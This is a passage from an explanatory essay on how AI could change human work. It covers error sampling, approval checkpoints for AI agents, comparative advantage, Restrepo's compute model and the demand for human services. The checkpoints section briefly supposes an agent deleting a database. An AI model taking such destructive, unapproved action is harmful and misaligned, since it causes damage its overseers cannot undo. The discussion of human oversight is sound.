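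AI can do much of the work that a proof checker does not. When Anthropic's agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, and the agents checked one another's intermediate statements. A false intermediate statement could lead to wasted work, but it could not make a sound kernel accept a false theorem.

### Samples and checkpoints

Catalini and colleagues think that people will inevitably check only a sample of what machines produce. Even a small random sample can show that errors are rare. If a bank clerk examines 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds no mistakes, the bank can be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent, provided that she would have noticed any mistake. She would need to check the same number whether the software made 100,000 decisions that month or 100 million. To show with the same confidence that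 the error rate is below 0.1 per cent, she would need about 3,000 decisions without a mistake.

If she notices only half the mistakes, finding none in a sample of 300 means the error rate is probably below 2 per cent. The bank can estimate how many she misses by planting known errors, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. It could also have trainees decide the sampled files by hand before they see the software's answers, which would give them some of the practice that automation took away.

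Checking a sample of decisions measures the average error rate but does little for the individuals those decisions affect. An error rate of 1 per cent in a million decisions still means 10,000 mistakes, and the clerk checking the sample will have seen hardly any of them. Sampling is also poor protection against mistakes that nobody can recognise until years later, and against rare disasters. If an agent deletes a database, checking a sample of its work afterwards is too late to prevent the damage.

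For such actions, people can approve particular steps in advance. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, advises organisations to set checkpoints where a person must approve an agent's actions, such as before high-stakes or irreversible ones. The bank's agent might collect documents and calculate repayments by itself, then wait for approval before paying out a loan. If only two of a job's 200 steps needed approval, the clerk would have much more time to think about each approval.

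Choosing the two steps is the difficult part. Relins and Birks give the example of an incident report summary, which looks like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether to escalate a concern about somebody's safety. By then, the summary may already contain the important mistake. The supervisor needs access to the original report and enough time to read it when something seems odd.

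Checkpoints also take more human work as machines do more. If the bank runs ten times as many agents, it gets ten times as many approval requests, but the sample it needs to estimate their error rate stays the same size. The bank can hire more people to approve loans, or it can raise the amount above which a loan needs approval and rely on samples for loans below that amount.

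## What would people do if machines could do all work?

If machines could do everything people can, they could both write a bank's letters and approve its loans, and no task would be left that only its clerk could do. The bank might still employ her. Economists usually explain this by comparative advantage, which David Ricardo made famous two centuries ago in his account of why countries trade.

### Comparative advantage

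Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 50 loan files or phone ten applicants, while the clerk can process one file or make one call. The machine is far better at both, but it could process five files in the time it takes to make one call. The clerk gives up only one file to make a call, so she has a comparative advantage in phoning. As long as the machine has other work waiting, she is more useful on the phone, because each call she makes frees the machine to process five files.

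The rent for those six minutes of machine time also limits her pay. If machine time rents for $200 an hour, her hour is worth $20. If the rent falls to $2 an hour, her hour is worth 20 cents, even though her comparative advantage is as large as before.

*On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer horses than they kept before the car. *AGI will not make labor worthless* replies that people, unlike horses, can use new technology, and that they will own the AI and spend some of the proceeds on one another's services. It accepts, though, that comparative advantage does not guarantee anyone enough to live on.

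Employing a person may also slow the machines down. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Philip Trammell agreed that people might fit badly into work organised for much faster machines. The O-ring argument would then count against employing people, because one slow human step could spoil the rest of the work. If the machine needed seven minutes to brief the clerk and check her call, the bank would lose by using her even if she worked for nothing.

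### An economy that runs on compute

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, works out what general AI would do to a whole economy. He defines general AI as the ability to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute, which includes computing capacity and, for physical work, the energy to run machines. That amount may be enormous, so a job that can be automated may not be worth automating. He also assumes that compute keeps growing without limit.

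In his model, bottleneck work is work the economy needs more of to keep growing. If people or machines don't do more of it, growth stops or the price of that work rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work is valued, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. He suggests crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges as examples, and says the work of academic economists may be another.

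The bank can represent an economy in which all work is a bottleneck. Each loan is worth $24 and needs one processed file and one phone call. The machine uses 100 units of compute an hour, and it needs two units for a file and ten for a call. Each of the 100 clerks needs an hour for either task.

Suppose machines can at first process files but not make phone calls. The clerks can make 100 calls an hour, so the bank makes 100 loans an hour however much compute it has. Once machines can make calls too, 12 units of compute produce a loan without any human work. Each call a clerk makes saves ten units, so the clerks add the equivalent of 1,000 units. With 5,000 units of its own, the bank has the equivalent of 6,000 and can make 500 loans an hour.

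Output is now linear in compute and labour. Another 12 units always add one loan, and another clerk always adds as much as ten units would. Neither has to wait for more of the other. In symbols, output is

*A* × (*Q* + *S*),

where *Q* is the amount of compute, *S* is the compute that people save by working, and *A* is what one unit produces, here $2. If people alone did some supplementary work, its value would be a separate addition.

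The formula also gives the clerk's wage. Ten units of compute can do an hour of her work, and each unit would earn $2 elsewhere, so her wage is $20 an hour. An employer would use a machine rather than pay her more, and competition between employers would stop them from paying her less. The table shows what happens as compute grows.

| Compute per hour | Loans per hour | Value of loans | Clerks' total pay | Clerks' share |
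|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 units | 500 | $12,000 | $2,000 | 17% |
| 11,000 units | 1,000 | $24,000 | $2,000 | 8% |
| 119,000 units | 10,000 | $240,000 | $2,000 | 0.8% |

The clerks' pay stays the same while everything else grows, so their share of income tends towards zero. The owners of compute receive the rest.

A growing economy needs machines to both process files and make phone calls, even though Ricardo's principle might seem to imply that they should leave the phone to people. The number of clerks is fixed, so if machines only processed files, the extra files would pile up with nobody to make the calls. The clerks still do best by phoning, because that saves the most compute.

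By contrast, machines may never take over supplementary work. Suppose guiding museum visitors for an hour would also take ten units of compute, worth $20, but visitors will pay only $15. A machine could do the job perfectly well, but nobody will give up $20 of compute to earn $15, so a person does it for $15. If the price rose above $20, machines would start doing it too. No system depends on the guides, so if they all resigned, visitors would be disappointed, but power stations, laboratories and deliveries would carry on. Restrepo writes that "we would not be missed" in a world with general AI, whereas the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today.

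### Would workers be better off?

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as in an economy without AI, because they could always set up a zone without AI and work there as before. In the example, 100 clerks without machines would have to split their time between files and calls. They would make 50 loans an hour, worth $12 per clerk, less than the $20 they earn alongside general AI.

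In *Discussion*, Neil Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) reply that today's workers are starting from an economy that is already partly automated. The clerks did best when machines could process files but not make phone calls. Because compute was plentiful, each extra call made another $24 loan possible, and an hour of a clerk's time was worth the full $24. Once machines could also make the calls, an hour of a clerk's time was worth only $20. Restrepo expects sudden falls like this if compute is plentiful and new AI abilities arrive one at a time. If compute is scarce, he expects a gradual transition in which total wages rise.

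The zone without AI also needs land and energy, and it has to compete with data centres for them. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that if such inputs are essential and hard to expand, wages could fall below what a person needs to survive. Restrepo accepts that his guarantee for wages fails in this case. He replies that wages and income from land together would still rise, and that people own the land. However, workers who own no land would not receive the income from it.

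### Do the assumptions hold?

Compute may not keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Thompson and colleagues note that the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48 per cent in 1994–2004 to 8 per cent in 2008–2013. By Restrepo's own figures, his end state is also a long way off. He puts the world's computers at about 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second and a human brain at between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup>. Even at the lower figure for the brain, those computers would match at most 100,000 brains and would need to grow about 80,000-fold to match eight billion.

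Better algorithms could shorten the wait by doing the same work with less compute. Thompson and colleagues report that algorithmic improvements between 2014 and 2023 helped language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. One of their reasons for expecting a long delay also no longer holds. They cited a best AI score of 16 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as a sign that some abilities might need vastly more compute, but the best models now solve nearly all of the puzzles.

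Restrepo's assumption that compute can do all valuable work is harder to defend. He argues that a therapist who is always available, never tires and knows a patient perfectly could make up for lacking a human touch. Thompson and colleagues doubt that this argument applies to athletes, because people watch sport partly to see other people struggle. They add that his main result holds even if machines cannot replace footballers, as long as they can do enough other kinds of work for output to keep growing.

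Restrepo's model economy also has no laws that reserve work for people. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) models jobs in which people still do some of the evaluation however capable AI becomes, and suggests that licensing and liability affect how much they do. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) similarly argues that law, rather than economics, guarantees a minimum amount of work for professionals who must answer for a decision.

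Such a law could be very expensive if it covered bottleneck work. If the law allowed only people to phone applicants, the bank with 5,000 units of compute would make 100 loans an hour instead of 500. The clerks would earn $400 more in total, and the economy would lose $9,600 of output. Trammell expects rules that reserve work for people to be temporary, because more efficient systems run by AI will tend to outcompete those that aren't. That seems likely for a rule this costly. But if Restrepo is right that judges' work is supplementary, a country could insist on human judges without slowing its growth much, and might do so for a very long time.

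### Routine problems and exceptions

Restrepo's model shows what people could earn, but not how they would work with machines inside a firm. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models firms in which less knowledgeable workers try to solve routine problems and pass the exceptions to more knowledgeable solvers. In this model, a person's knowledge is the share of problems she can solve alone.

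Suppose each worker takes on one problem an hour and can solve 60 per cent of them, and a solver needs half an hour for each of the rest. A worker then uses 12 minutes of the solver's time per hour, so one solver can support five workers. If she can solve 90 per cent of all problems, the team solves 4.5 an hour on average. The same six people working separately would solve 3.9.

Ide and Talamàs call AI basic if it knows as much as somebody who would have been a worker before AI, and advanced if it knows as much as a solver. They also distinguish AI that acts alone, taking on problems itself as well as helping others, from AI that can only assist people. The table gives hourly pay in their model if each solved problem is worth $100 and a solver needs half an hour per exception. It uses the assumptions from their illustrations that people's knowledge is evenly spread, and that basic AI can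 solve 42.5 per cent of problems and advanced AI 85 per cent.

| | Person who can solve no problems alone | Person who can solve every problem |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $36 | $158 |
| Basic AI that acts alone | $27 | $200 |
| Basic AI that only assists | $43 | $156 |
| Advanced AI that acts alone | $43 | $200 |
| Advanced AI that only assists | $85 | $124 |

Basic AI that acts alone hurts the least knowledgeable people because it competes with them for routine work. The best problem solvers also switch to supervising AI, so human workers get less expert help. Advanced AI that acts alone can give the least knowledgeable people that help, so their pay rises. People with middling knowledge then lose the most, since anyone who knows exactly as much as the AI always earns less than before.

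Advanced AI that only assists is best for the least knowledgeable people. Because it cannot take on problems itself, its compute has no better use and its help is almost free. A person who knows nothing can pass it every problem and keep the $85 it earns on average. The most knowledgeable person loses because she has to compete with this almost free advice.

Total output is higher when AI can act alone. A law that kept people in the loop by allowing AI only to assist would therefore be partly redistributive, raising pay at the bottom but lowering total output. Ide and Talamàs think the difference between AI that acts alone and AI that only assists may explain conflicting evidence about jobs. When a customer-support centre gave its staff an AI assistant, the less skilled workers improved most. But after ChatGPT's release, advertisements for entry-level office jobs fell while those for executives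 rose, as the model predicts for basic AI that acts alone.

Ide and Talamàs find that the most knowledgeable people gain from AI that acts alone as long as there are some problems it cannot solve, but that even these people lose if it can solve everything. They also find that if there is more compute than there are problems to use it on, everyone who knows less than the AI is unemployed.

Firms may pay people for their ability to coordinate with others as well as for their knowledge. In the model from *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), people can earn more than an AI that far exceeds them in every field if they are sufficiently better at coordinating with others. In one scenario, people who are good at producing things lose their jobs and people who are good at coordinating keep theirs, though wages fall for both groups. A general AI would presumably learn to coordinate too, unless people's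 advantage came from a preference for dealing with other people.

### Work valued because a person does it

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas defines the "relational sector" as the part of the economy where human involvement is part of what customers buy. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality as well as art. A job can belong to this sector even if machines do most of its tasks. For example, software might handle the insurance forms and find a patient's tumour, while the patient pays extra to hear the diagnosis from a doctor.

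Some of these jobs have already survived machines that could replace them. EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* gives the example of the player piano, invented in 1895. Bars still hire pianists, and the United States has more than 200,000 working musicians and composers, the most since at least 1850. Restaurants have had tablets for ordering and paying since 2013, yet about 1.9 million Americans still wait tables. One reader of the article noted, however, that the population has grown much faster than the number of musicians, so there are about half as many per American as in 1900.

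Estimates of the sector's size depend heavily on what counts. Imas says the sector's broad categories employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. But that includes many workers whose customers might happily accept a machine, such as a hotel receptionist serving a guest who only wants a key. At the other extreme, Trammell notes in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that Americans spend only 1.1 per cent of GDP on arts, entertainment and recreation, and that wages in those industries come to less than 0.6 per cent.

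Imas expects the sector to grow as people get richer. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 per cent do now, because machines made food cheap and people spent the savings on other things. He cites research that attributes more than three quarters of such shifts between industries to rising incomes. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap is wider for restaurants, entertainment and education.

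Even a mild taste for human services could have a large effect. Trammell illustrates this with a person whose satisfaction is

10(1 − e<sup>−*K*</sup>) + (1 − e<sup>−*L*</sup>),

where *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods she has and *L* is the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can give her up to ten units of satisfaction and human services only one. But she gets tired of both, and only the machine-made goods keep multiplying. If *L* stays at 1 and prices reflect what a little more of each is worth to her, human services take about 52 per cent of her spending when *K* is 5 and 99 per cent when *K* is 10. Labour's share of income rises here instead of vanishing, because extra machine-made goods become almost worthless to her. Restrepo's model rules this out by assuming that doubling all work doubles the value of output, which Thompson and colleagues also question.

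Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to approach zero, mainly because machines will also create new things for people to want. In a comment on Imas's essay, he writes that we are hundreds of times richer than people in the Dark Ages but still spend almost nothing on human performers, presumably because inventors kept giving us other things to buy. What today's billionaires buy is therefore a poor guide to what ordinary people will buy once they are as rich, because there will be different things to choose from by then.

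Human services also take up the customer's time. Someone who spends an evening at a concert can't spend it on the entertainment machines offer, and if that entertainment becomes good enough, she may stay at home even when the concert is free. Trammell thinks rich passengers who prefer a Waymo would likewise turn down a free ride with a human driver.

Imas replies that he predicts only that human services will remain a substantial part of the economy, not that labour's share will be high. The two forecasts can both be true for a long time. If total income grew a hundredfold and labour's share fell from 60 per cent to 6, workers would still earn ten times as much as before.

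Nobody has good data on how much extra people would pay for a person in most jobs. When Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints, being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of human-made work and 21 per cent to the value of work made with AI. *Human-Provenance Verification* reports from the same research that even slight AI involvement lowered bids a great deal. If patients felt the same way about medicine, a doctor whose software did nearly everything might not be able to charge much for delivering the news. But art is an unusual purchase, and listeners' preference for human music is often small. Imas wants researchers to ask customers what they would pay for a service with and without a person in each task.

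The size of the sector also depends on who has money to spend. If a few people own most of the compute, they will need only so many waiters and tutors, and they may prefer to invest in more machines. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing its returns. Millions of people could then afford to hire one another. Some would probably stop working, which would raise the pay of those who still wanted to work.
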